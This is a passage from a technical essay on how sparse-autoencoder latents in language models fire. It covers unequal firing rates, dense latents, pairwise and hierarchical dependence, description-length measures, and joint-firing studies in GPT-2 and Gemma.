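| Independent firing at unequal rates | Pairs fire together much more or less often than pᵢpⱼ | Some latents are dense, and inputs share many latents |
| Pairwise dependence | Groups of three or more fire together at rates that the pairs do not explain | Some latents fire in clusters, and others exclude each other |
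| Hierarchy | A specific feature fires without its general parent | Some combinations never occur |

Theorists often treat the top two models together. *Local Identifiability of l₁-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015), for example, analyses both codes with a fixed number of active entries and codes in which each entry is active independently with a fixed probability. For large m, the main difference is in L0, which in the example has a standard deviation of 8 under independent firing and zero under the uniform model. Both models fail when firing rates differ widely. The dense latents described by Sun and colleagues fire on over 10% of tokens, which is at least 25 times the uniform rate in the example.

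Giving each latent its own rate is easy if L0 can vary, because each latent can then fire independently with its own probability. Survey statisticians call this Poisson sampling. For a TopK SAE, the matching null model needs both unequal rates and a fixed number of active latents. Ruetz and Schnass (2022), in *Bounds for matrices of inclusion probabilities in rejective sampling*, study the standard construction, which samples each latent independently and discards every draw that does not have exactly k active latents.

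Keeping only the draws with exactly k active latents changes the firing rates. With three latents whose coins have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the draws with exactly one active latent give firing rates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Joint rates are also no longer products of the firing rates. Ruetz and Schnass prove that, if the coin probabilities add up to k, each firing rate is at most twice its coin's probability and at least that probability multiplied by one minus the largest coin probability. When every latent is rare, many results for independent firing therefore still hold with slightly worse constants. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (2023) relies on this and assumes that no coin probability exceeds 1/6, which would exclude very dense latents.

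Independent firing also limits how much L0 can vary. The variance of L0 is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the firing rate of latent i, and this is always less than the average L0. The BatchTopK SAE of Bussmann and colleagues activated one latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Independent firing can't plausibly produce both values, whatever the firing rates. With an average of 64, an L0 of 1 would be almost 8 standard deviations below the mean, and a much lower average would make 80 about as improbable.

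Variation in L0 complicates the search for dependent pairs, because inputs with many active latents contribute many more pairs. Under the hypergeometric model, two latents that fire on nᵢ and nⱼ of N inputs are expected to fire together on nᵢnⱼ/N of them. Suppose half of the inputs have 32 active latents and half have 96, with uniform sets in each group. The firing rate is still 0.39%, but every pair fires together about 19 times per million inputs instead of 15. For sparse codes, this variation multiplies the expected number of joint firings by roughly the average of L0² divided by the square of the average L0, which is 1.25 here.

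*How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) identifies this kind of unevenness as the leading correction to the hypergeometric prediction in sparse networks that link two types of item, as firings link latents and inputs. A null model that preserves both the latents' firing rates and the inputs' L0 values removes the effect. If two latents fire together more often than pᵢpⱼ but no more often than this model predicts, they are not independent, though the excess gives no reason to think they are related.

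### Dependence between pairs

A Gaussian copula is one of two common ways to build in pairwise dependence. Each feature is assigned a normally distributed random number, with chosen correlations between the numbers. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set to give the desired firing rate. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses this method to generate artificial data with 16,384 features and an average L0 of 34. If all the correlations are zero, the features fire independently at unequal rates.

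For rare features, a weak correlation can have a large effect on joint firing. If two features each fire on 0.39% of inputs and their underlying numbers have a correlation of 0.1, they fire together about 34 times in a million inputs, more than double the 15 expected by chance. The correlation between their firing indicators is only about 0.005, so a researcher who looked at correlation coefficients would probably dismiss this pair.

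The other method is the Ising model from statistical physics. With sᵢ as the firing indicator of latent i, it gives each active set the probability

P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here hᵢ controls how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ controls how strongly latents i and j attract or repel each other. Bhalla and colleagues fit this model to SAE codes to find groups of latents that cover one concept. The model has the highest entropy of all distributions with the observed firing rates and joint firing rates, so it adds no structure beyond those measurements. If Jᵢⱼ is zero, latents i and j are independent once the state of every other latent is known. The model can therefore distinguish a direct link between two latents from one that arises through a third, which a raw joint count cannot. But the model has many parameters, since 16,384 latents have 134 million possible couplings.

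A pairwise model can fail only on groups of three or more latents. Under the parity rule from the toy table in the first section, for example, every pair looks like two independent coin flips. The fitted couplings are therefore zero, and the model predicts sets of odd size half of the time, although they never occur. Bhalla and colleagues point to neuroscience research in which pairwise interactions accounted for most of the correlation in groups of neurons. That is encouraging for the method, but SAE latents need not behave like neurons.

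In the hierarchy of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 10,880 of the 16,384 features belong to 128 trees. After drawing the features from the copula, the generator switches off every child whose parent is inactive and lets at most one child of each parent fire. "Golden retriever" then never occurs without "dog". A Gaussian copula whose correlations are all strictly between −1 and 1 can't rule out any combination of features completely, and neither can an Ising model with finite couplings. Both give every combination a positive probability. But each rule in the trees involves only two features, so an Ising model with infinitely strong couplings can represent trees built from otherwise independent features. Hierarchy is therefore a more specific hypothesis than pairwise dependence, and it needs far fewer parameters.

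### Code length measures dependence

The ladder can also be expressed in bits. Suppose a sender transmits codes to a receiver, and both have agreed on a probability model Q. An ideal compression scheme uses −log₂ Q(z) bits for code z, so codes that are more likely under Q take fewer bits. If the true distribution is P, the average number of bits is lowest when Q = P, and this minimum is the entropy H(z).

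Now let the sender treat latents as independent, using the correct distribution for each one. The average cost is the sum of the separate entropies, H(z₁) + … + H(zₘ), and the excess over the minimum is

C = H(z₁) + … + H(zₘ) − H(z)

This is the mutual information from the first section, also called total correlation. It is never negative, so a code length computed under independence is an upper bound. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound for the related problem of compressing sparse activations inside language models to save memory during training.

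For the parity rule, encoding four coins separately takes 4 bits, but only eight sets are possible, all equally likely, so 3 bits are enough and C is 1 bit. For the uniform model with 16,384 latents, a code that assumes independent firing at equal rates takes 604.2 bits, and the true entropy is 599.8 bits. The difference of about 4.3 bits is less than 1% of the code length and, as with the spike process, comes from the fixed number of active latents.

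The excess measures dependence only if the sender uses each latent's own firing rate. In the earlier example with 128 dense latents, independent firing has an entropy of about 438 bits. A sender who assumed equal rates would need 604 bits and might wrongly attribute the extra 166 to dependence.

Several published calculations make such simplifying assumptions. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) computes the entropy of inputs whose features are each off independently with the same probability. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) assumes independent features with equal rates within each cluster of data. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with codes that activate latents in blocks. It counts log₂(m choose k) bits for every SAE active set, as if all sets of k latents were equally likely, so any regularity in those sets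 doesn't lower the count.

Nobody can measure the entropy of thousands of latents directly, because almost no active set occurs often enough to estimate its probability. But if any other model, such as a pairwise or hierarchical one, compresses fresh codes to fewer bits than the independent model does, then the total dependence C is at least as large as the saving.

### Description length as a way to choose SAEs

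In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a way to communicate activations. The sender transmits the code, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one with the minimal description length (MDL), which they call an MDL-SAE. The decoder also has to be sent, but only once, so its share of the total length is negligible for a large dataset.

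For a quick estimate, they use the bound

description length ≲ L0 · (B + log₂ m)

where B is the number of bits for the strength of each active latent. For an SAE on the language model GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation entries directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the SAE reconstructs only 93% of the variance.

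They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits for it. This seems to be an arithmetic error. The index of one such latent takes 1,999 bits. The bound adds the 7 bits to this, which gives 2,006, whereas multiplying by 7 gives the reported 13,993. The SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but its advantage over this extreme is much smaller than reported.

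Like the 896-bit list above, the 1,405 bits also include bits that encode an arbitrary order. With 25,000 latents and an average L0 of 65, entropy is highest, at about 652 bits, when latents fire independently at equal rates. Unequal rates or dependence can only lower this entropy. Adding 455 bits for the strengths gives an upper bound of about 1,107 bits for any SAE with these averages.

To select models, Ayonrinde and colleagues use a tighter bound. They round the latent values to a limited precision, compute the entropy of each latent from its observed distribution, and add the entropies. They tested it on small images of handwritten digits, using BatchTopK SAEs with matched reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Wider, sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower, denser ones had latents for small fragments.

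They justify adding the entropies by a property they call independent additivity, which requires the explanation of a code to be the sum of the explanations of its latents. A linear decoder has this property because it adds up one direction per latent. But this does not make the latents statistically independent. A reader may understand "dog" and "golden retriever" separately even though the second implies the first. The summed entropies give the number of bits needed to describe each latent without reference to the rest. That may be the right measure for a human reader, but a code that used the dependencies between latents could be shorter.

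Their example of animals and birds shows the gap. Suppose half of all inputs involve an animal, and half of those involve a bird. An SAE might learn a latent for "bird" and another for "animal other than a bird", which never fire together. Each fires on a quarter of inputs and has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so encoding them separately takes 1.62 bits. A sender can do better by using 1 bit to say whether there is an animal and, only if there is, another bit to say whether it is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits on average, which is the true entropy, and the 0.12 bits saved measure the dependence between the two latents. Encoding "animal" and "bird" as two separate latents, ignoring the link between them, uses 1.81 bits.

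If two dictionaries encode the same facts, so that their codes have the same true entropy, the dictionary whose latents have the smaller sum of separate entropies has the less dependent latents. Choosing by description length then amounts to choosing the dictionary closer to claim A, while choosing by L0 does not.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two features, A and B, each present on 10% of inputs, and an optional third latent for "A and B together". With the third latent, at most one latent is active at a time, so L0 is always lower. If A and B are independent, describing the activations takes 0.938 bits with two latents and 0.954 with three, so two latents give the shorter description. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, three latents need only 0.685 bits, while two still need 0.938.

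Later work on compression does not always count the bits needed to specify which latents are active. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) measures description length by average L0 alone. Under this measure, as with the L0 penalty in training, dependence between latents can matter only by changing which dictionary is best.

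## Do latents fire equally often?

If active sets were uniform, every latent would have the same firing rate, k/m. This is the easiest prediction of claim C to test, because it only requires counting each latent's firings. With 16,384 latents and 64 active on each token, each latent would fire about 3,906 times in a million tokens. The standard deviation would be 62, so nearly all latents would fire between 3,650 and 4,160 times.

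### The spread of firing rates

Latents in trained SAEs fire at very different rates. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the small language model Pythia-160M. The table groups the latents of their TopK SAE by firing rate. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and that of its counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start.

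| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Similarity across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The most frequent latents fire on up to 59% of tokens, millions of times as often as the rarest. Rare latents are also less reproducible, so synthetic data with equally common features would hide one of the main weaknesses of SAEs.

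Word frequencies in English roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of a word is inversely proportional to its rank. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a similar curve to the latents of public SAEs from Gao and colleagues:

firing rate of the latent with rank r ∝ 1/(r + β)^α

For GPT-2, α was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. The fit was close (R² = 0.982), but beyond a rank of about 20,000 the latents fired much less often than the curve predicts. The SAE of Song and colleagues has a similar shortfall. If its latents followed a Zipf curve exactly, the rarest of the five groups would be the largest, but that group has only 127 latents. The Zipf curve therefore describes common latents fairly well but rare ones poorly.

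Ayonrinde suggests that training causes part of the shortfall. A latent that seldom fires receives few gradient updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less. Some latents eventually die, meaning they never fire. Ayonrinde cites figures of 64.7% dead latents in Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE and 90% in Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE, where countermeasures reduced the share to 7%.

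Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. Bricken and colleagues called a latent dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being called dead by this test, so some "dead" latents may just fire very rarely. Under the uniform model with the numbers above, the chance that even one latent would go that long without firing is effectively zero.

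### Dense latents

Dense latents, at the other extreme, fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers suspected that they were artefacts of training, and some added a penalty to the loss to remove them. Sun and colleagues studied dense latents mainly in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the layers of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents.

To test whether training creates dense latents by itself, they trained TopK SAEs on the model's final layer. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had virtually no dense latents, though some should have appeared if they were a by-product of training. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents did appear. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense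 latents settled within about the first 100,000 steps, so longer training did not remove them.

This is good evidence that dense latents come from particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that each corresponds to a single dense feature. Several sparse features could lie in the same subspace, and an SAE could merge them into one dense latent. Removing the subspace would then remove those features too. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be such mixtures. They also point out that dense latents fire together so often that an SAE can reconstruct the activations as well from combinations of the true directions as from the directions themselves.

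Sun and colleagues looked for the opposite pairs mentioned in the first section by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder weights by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They scored each latent by its largest product. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2. Such pairs help explain the high firing rates. If the quantity a pair represents is almost never near zero, one latent or the other fires on nearly every token, so at least one of them must fire on about half of tokens or more.

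Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents into six kinds with automated tests:

| Kind | Test | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The activation's component along the latent's direction correlates with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text (rank correlation beyond ±0.4) | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the text throughout |
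| Context-binding | Steering along the latent changes the topic of the model's output in the predicted direction (over 75% of changes) | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder weight lies in ten directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of dense latents in the final layer |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses most share a first letter | 20% of dense latents in the final layer |
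| Meaningful-word | Knowing whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing (AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing) | Mostly early layers |
| Principal component | The latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Usually one opposite pair per layer |

The context-binding latents are the most surprising because their meaning seems to change between documents. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite fired on passages about looking for a buyer. In another text, the same two fired on healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue texts with and without steering towards each latent of a pair, then asked another language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the most successful pairs, it rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples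 came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may therefore mark whichever topic is active, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents represent a hard-to-name abstract property.

There is more direct evidence that one pair of nullspace latents has a function. Their activity correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Removing their direction lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze the scale of the model's final normalisation step. This suggests the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through that step. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy.

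The share of dense latents was stable across layers 5 to 23 and rose in the last two layers. In the final layer, the 21 dense alphabet latents were a fifth of all dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. The six kinds cover less than half of all dense latents, and most of the analysis used one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer. The findings suggest that high firing rates are not generally a defect of the SAE, but they don't establish that every dense latent is meaningful.

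### Forcing equal rates on an SAE

Ayonrinde had also tried imposing equal rates, using the Feature Choice SAE. It gives each latent a quota of tokens per batch and keeps that latent's highest values. The quotas can be equal or follow the Zipf curve. Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice SAE, by contrast, works much like BatchTopK.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, with batches of 1,536 tokens and 0.8% of latents active per token. Zipf quotas beat equal quotas by more than 10% in loss recovered, which measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains when reconstructions replace its activations.

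Equal quotas do badly because features occur at very different rates. Each latent fires on about 12 tokens per batch. A feature present on 20% of tokens occurs about 307 times per batch, so its latent would miss most of them. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is absent from more than 98% of batches, but its latent would still have to fire 12 times in each.

The result shows that one skewed allocation works better than a flat one. It doesn't show that Zipf's law works better than other skewed curves, because Ayonrinde reports no comparison with them. The paper gives the result in a single sentence, without separate figures for the two versions. The training procedure also favours the Zipf version. It first trains a Mutual Choice SAE with an extra loss that revives latents whose rates fall well below the Zipf curve, and only then imposes quotas. If the SAEs with equal quotas started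 the same way, their later training had to undo a skewed distribution. A quota fixes how often each latent fires but not which latents fire together, so the experiment doesn't test independence.

### Skewed rates with independent features

Synthetic data make it possible to vary the rates while keeping features independent. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, switched each feature on independently, with a probability that depends on its rank r:

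pᵣ = min(1, C/r^β)

Here β is the exponent, not the offset in Ayonrinde's curve. At β = 0 all rates are equal, and a larger β makes them more skewed. Choi and colleagues set C so that the rates add up to 60 before being capped at 1. They used 768-dimensional activations, between 3,072 and 12,288 features, and a million samples per setting. They compared six types of SAE with their own method, ConSDL, which has no encoder. For each sample, ConSDL searches for the best sparse code under the current dictionary, re-estimates the strengths of the active latents to undo shrinkage, then updates the dictionary. It also penalises latents that fire together and have very similar directions.

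The table shows how well three of the methods recovered the dictionary. The score is the average cosine similarity between true and learned directions, matched one to one. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and unrelated random directions would score about 0.15.

| Method | Features | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| ReLU SAE | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
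| TopK SAE | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| TopK SAE | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| ConSDL | 3,072 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ConSDL | 12,288 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that SAEs do worse as dictionaries grow and rates become more skewed. This holds for smaller dictionaries, where scores can drop steeply even though no two features are correlated. But with skew, the TopK SAE's score rises from 0.18 to 0.36 with 12,288 features, and from 0.23 at β = 0 to 0.51 at β = 0.7 with 9,216 features. A likely reason is that equal rates provide too few training examples of each feature, while skewed rates provide many examples of the common ones. Skew can therefore help an SAE that would otherwise learn almost nothing, although its score remains poor.

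ConSDL's high scores show that these dictionaries can be recovered even when firing rates are skewed. The SAEs fail because of how they learn. At β = 1, however, ConSDL's codes are less accurate than its dictionary, and it activated 103 to 128 latents per sample, more than twice the true number.

At β = 1, the formula gives the six most common features a rate of 1, so they are present in every sample. Capping rates at 1 also reduces the average number of active features from 60 to about 50. Poor recovery at this setting may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding features that are always on, as well as the long tail of rare ones.

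The same data show that latents can die even when no features are missing. With 12,288 features, the TopK SAE had no dead latents up to β = 0.7 but 1,723 at β = 1, or 14% of the dictionary. At β = 1, even the rarest feature occurs about 490 times in a million samples.

Song and colleagues also used synthetic data in which feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, but they drew all the features in each sample from one cluster, so the features are dependent as well as unequally frequent.

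### Unequal rates raise overlap without dependence

Suppose again that an SAE has 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 64, that its latents fire independently, and that the latent with rank r fires at rate c/√r. The sum of 1/√r over all ranks is about 254.5, so c must be 64/254.5, or about 0.251. The most common latent then fires on 25% of tokens and the rarest on 0.2%, a much narrower range than in the SAE of Song and colleagues.

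The expected overlap between two unrelated tokens, again the sum of the squared rates, is now

Σ pᵣ² = c² · Σ 1/r ≈ 0.0632 × 10.28 ≈ 0.65

Latents do not fire equally often, and this makes tokens more likely to share them. If all latents fired at the same rate, two tokens would share 0.25 latents on average and would have a 78% chance of sharing none. With the actual rates, that chance falls to 52%. The 100 most common latents, 0.6% of the dictionary, account for half of the overlap.

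Joint firing counts change even more. Under the uniform model, any two latents fire together about 15 times in a million tokens. With unequal rates, the two most common latents fire together about 44,700 times and the two rarest about four times. The latents are still independent by construction, so the second most common one fires on 17.8% of tokens whether or not the first one does.

Steeper curves have larger effects. If the rates follow the curve Ayonrinde fitted to GPT-2, capped at 1 and with the same average L0, the expected overlap is about 9. In the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, the roughly 105 dense latents alone contribute more than 1 to the expected overlap, since each has a squared rate above 0.01.

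The unequal firing rates therefore refute claim C, but they are not evidence against claim A, because they don't show that latents depend on each other. Equal rates would not support claim A either, since all six rules in the first section's toy table gave equal rates and only two satisfied claim A.

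## Do latents fire together more or less often than chance?

To test claim A, researchers compare how often latents fire together with how often they would if each fired at its own rate regardless of the others. Suppose that latent i fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, latent j on 50, and both on 20:

| | j fires | j is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| i fires | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| i is silent | 30 | 870 | 900 |
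| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Independent latents with these rates would fire together on 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 tokens. These two fire together four times as often, but whether that is a strong link depends on how strength is measured.

### What each measure corrects for

Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the two firing rates and pᵢⱼ the share of tokens on which both latents fire. The ratio of observed to expected joint firings is pᵢⱼ/(pᵢpⱼ), which is 4 in this example. For independent latents the ratio is 1, regardless of how often each one fires.

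Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens where both latents fire by the number where at least one does, which gives 20/130, or 0.15. It ignores tokens where neither fires, so adding 1,000 of them leaves it at 0.15 but doubles the ratio to 8.

The phi correlation is the ordinary correlation between two firing indicators:

φ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

Here it is 0.23. It subtracts the joint firing expected by chance and then scales the difference by how much each indicator varies.

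Mutual information uses all four cells of the table. With a and b standing for "fires" or "silent", it is

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))]

which comes to 0.024 bits. It registers attraction and avoidance alike.

The next table compares this pair with three others, again in 1,000 tokens.

| Pair | Firings of i, j and both | Observed/expected | Jaccard | Phi | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
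| The example above | 100, 50, 20 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.024 bits |
| j fires only when i does | 100, 50, 50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.186 bits |
| i and j never fire together | 100, 50, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.008 bits |
| Two independent dense latents | 500, 500, 250 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 bits |

Jaccard similarity is higher for the independent pair in the last row than for the dependent pair in the first, so a high value is not evidence against independence. Phi and mutual information can easily miss avoidance. In the third row, the two latents never fire together, yet phi is only −0.08, the lowest value possible at these firing rates. For two latents that each fire on 0.39% of tokens, the lowest possible phi is −0.004.

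None of these four measures can distinguish a direct link between two latents from one that runs through a third. For example, "plaintiff" and "statute" latents may fire together because each fires alongside a latent for legal text. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure of conditional dependence, such as the couplings of an Ising model, which accounts for the values of all the other latents.

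### Joint firing in GPT-2 and Gemma

In a summer 2024 project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared how often SAE latents fired together to the product of their firing rates. They used seven ReLU SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152 latents, and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

In both models, joint firing rates were more spread out than they would be if latents fired independently. Many pairs fired together much less often than the product of their individual rates implies, and some much more often. Strongly linked pairs became less common as the SAEs got wider. Clarke and colleagues conclude that finer-grained latents fire more independently.

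They also report that the average rate of joint firing per pair fell with every increase in width. This is weaker evidence, because independent latents would show the same decline. In GPT-2, the average number of active latents rose with width at first but levelled off at about 30 per token. If that average stays the same while the total number of latents doubles, each latent fires about half as often, and the expected rate of joint firing per pair falls to about a quarter.

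The size of the sample also limits the comparison for wide SAEs. Clarke and colleagues describe a sample of 2.048 million tokens. With 49,152 latents and 30 active at a time, an average pair would fire together only 0.7 times. Observed counts are whole numbers, so they would be more spread out than the expected counts even if every latent were independent. With 768 latents, even if only 10 were active at a time, an average pair would fire together more than 300 times, which is enough to show real departures from independence. The evidence against independence is therefore clearest for the narrow SAEs.

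### Are most latents independent?

Clarke and colleagues state in their summary that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters. They built a graph linking any two latents that fire together, with each link weighted by Jaccard similarity. Almost all the latents were connected, so they removed links weaker than a cut-off, chosen so that the largest connected group had no more than 200 latents. They called latents with no remaining links "isolated".

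An isolated latent may still depend on others, because the search stops when the groups are small enough, even if the links it removed were stronger than chance. Jaccard similarity also cannot show whether two latents fire together less often than chance, and it is low for pairs with very different firing rates. If a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, always together with one that fires on 10%, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.01, although they fire together ten times as often as chance predicts. Pruning would probably remove this link, and so miss hierarchical relationships such as the one between "golden retriever" and "dog".

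In one of their own examples, from layer 0 of GPT-2, latents for the months form a cluster, but the latent for May is isolated. It is hard to see why May would be independent of its context when the other months are not.

The cut-off also makes SAEs of different widths harder to compare. A group of 200 latents is 26% of the smallest SAE but 0.4% of the largest. Clarke and colleagues found that the share of latents in clusters fell with width before levelling off, and the fixed cut-off may explain part of that fall.

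For GPT-2, they also counted a latent as active only if its value exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise. Suppose latent j in the worked example is below this threshold on 15 of the 20 tokens where both latents fire, and above it on the other 30 tokens where j fires. After thresholding, the pair fires together on 5 tokens, against 3.5 expected by chance, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.4. If the weak values fell on tokens where i does not fire, the threshold would raise the ratio. The safer conclusion is that most latents are not strongly associated with any particular latent that fires about as often.

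### Composition and ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues then inspected clusters by hand and found two common reasons for latents to fire together. The first is composition, in which a combination of latents carries a meaning that none of them has alone. One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. It has latents for "some of" and "all of", and one that looks like a latent for "one of" but fires throughout the cluster. When the "some of" and "all of" latents fire together, the phrase is usually in between, such as "many of" or "most of". Their relative strengths also vary with the phrase, with the "some of" latent stronger for "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger for "almost all of". Counts of joint firing therefore don't capture all of the dependence, because they leave out how strongly each latent fires.

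Because latents can compose, a researcher who studies one alone can misinterpret it. A cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 has one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that, studied alone, looks like a second latent for Tuesday. But the eighth latent fires together with the latent for whichever day is present when the token lacks a leading space.

The second reason is ambiguity. In layer 8 of GPT-2, different latents fire on "how" in a question and in phrases such as "how difficult this issue is". Both fire in ambiguous phrases such as "how I train you". Clarke and colleagues suggest that joint firing could measure a model's uncertainty about meaning. This needs more evidence, because two latents may also fire together whenever an activation lies between their directions, even if the model is not uncertain. Clarke and colleagues did not test whether joint firing predicts what the model does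 next.

The two reasons lead to different predictions for wider SAEs. Composition should become rarer, because a wide SAE can have a latent for "red circle", while a narrow one may have to combine "red" and "circle". Ambiguity may persist, because a wider SAE can assign separate latents to more meanings of a word. The amounts cluster gives some support to the related idea that sparser SAEs rely less on composition. In an SAE with an average L0 of 22 instead of about 80, a similar cluster separated the phrases more cleanly.

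Clarke and colleagues found these cases in a search they describe as non-exhaustive, so the cases show that composition exists but not how common it is. In most of the clusters they examined, the latents could still be interpreted one at a time.

### Shared context

Two latents can also fire together because they belong to the same kind of text, as with the legal texts and recipes in the first section. For example, two latents might each fire on 10% of tokens in one topic, independently of each other, and never fire in a second, equally common topic. Each latent then fires on 5% of tokens overall, so if the two were independent across both topics, they would fire together on 0.25% of tokens. They actually fire together on 1% of tokens in the first topic and none in the second, or 0.5% overall, which is twice the expected rate.

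More generally, let wₜ be the share of tokens that belong to topic t, and let qₜ and rₜ be the firing rates of the two latents in that topic. If the latents are independent within every topic, the excess of joint firing over chance is

pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ = Σₜ wₜqₜrₜ − (Σₜ wₜqₜ)(Σₜ wₜrₜ)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two firing rates across topics. It is positive if the latents favour the same topics and negative if they favour different ones.

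This mechanism alone can produce the broad distribution that Clarke and colleagues observed. If there were 100 equally common topics and each latent fired in only one, two latents from the same topic would fire together 100 times as often as chance predicts, even if they fired independently within that topic. About 1% of pairs would share a topic, and the rest would never fire together.

A self-driving model provides a real example of shared context. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained TopK SAEs on a model that plans a car's path. They dropped very rare and very common latents, linked pairs with a phi correlation above 0.35, and found four clusters of 27 to 64 latents. By assigning each scene to its most active cluster, they could identify the car's instruction (turn left, turn right or go straight) with 98.3% accuracy.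 The model receives this instruction as an input, so it is the same for every latent in a given scene. Speed was another shared factor, since two of the clusters separated slow from fast driving on straight routes.

Shared context makes latents statistically dependent, and a model of the codes that ignores this dependence will predict the wrong active sets. But the dependence is not evidence that the network treats two latents as a unit. One way to account for shared context is to compute the expected joint firing within each topic and add up the results. In the two-topic example, this gives exactly the observed 0.5%. Topics are hard to choose, because broad ones leave some shared context unaccounted for, while very narrow ones, such as the exact surrounding phrase, can account for almost any link.

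### Fixed k, special tokens and rare latents

A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of latents, k, on each input, but this has little effect on how often two latents fire together unless k is small. In the uniform model, two latents fire together less often than chance by a fraction of about 1/k, which is 1.6% for k = 64 and 50% for k = 2.

The effect on conditional dependence is much larger. If exactly k latents must fire and we know the state of every latent except i and j, then we also know whether neither, one or both of them fire. If exactly one fires, the state of i determines the state of j. A test that conditions on every other latent would therefore find strong dependence between any two latents in a TopK SAE, only because the count is fixed. Methods that condition on just a few latents largely avoid this, since the states of those few give little information about how many of the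 k places remain for i and j.

Special tokens have the opposite effect. Texts given to language models often begin with a marker token, and many latents may fire on it. Suppose two latents fire on the marker at the start of every 128-token text, and otherwise fire independently on 0.1% of tokens. They would fire together about 100 times as often as chance predicts, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and nearly all their joint firings would be on the marker. In Gemma, Clarke and colleagues found that joint firing on the marker was so common that their search for a cut-off removed all but the strongest links, so they excluded special tokens and started again. The GPT-2 SAEs had been trained without that marker.

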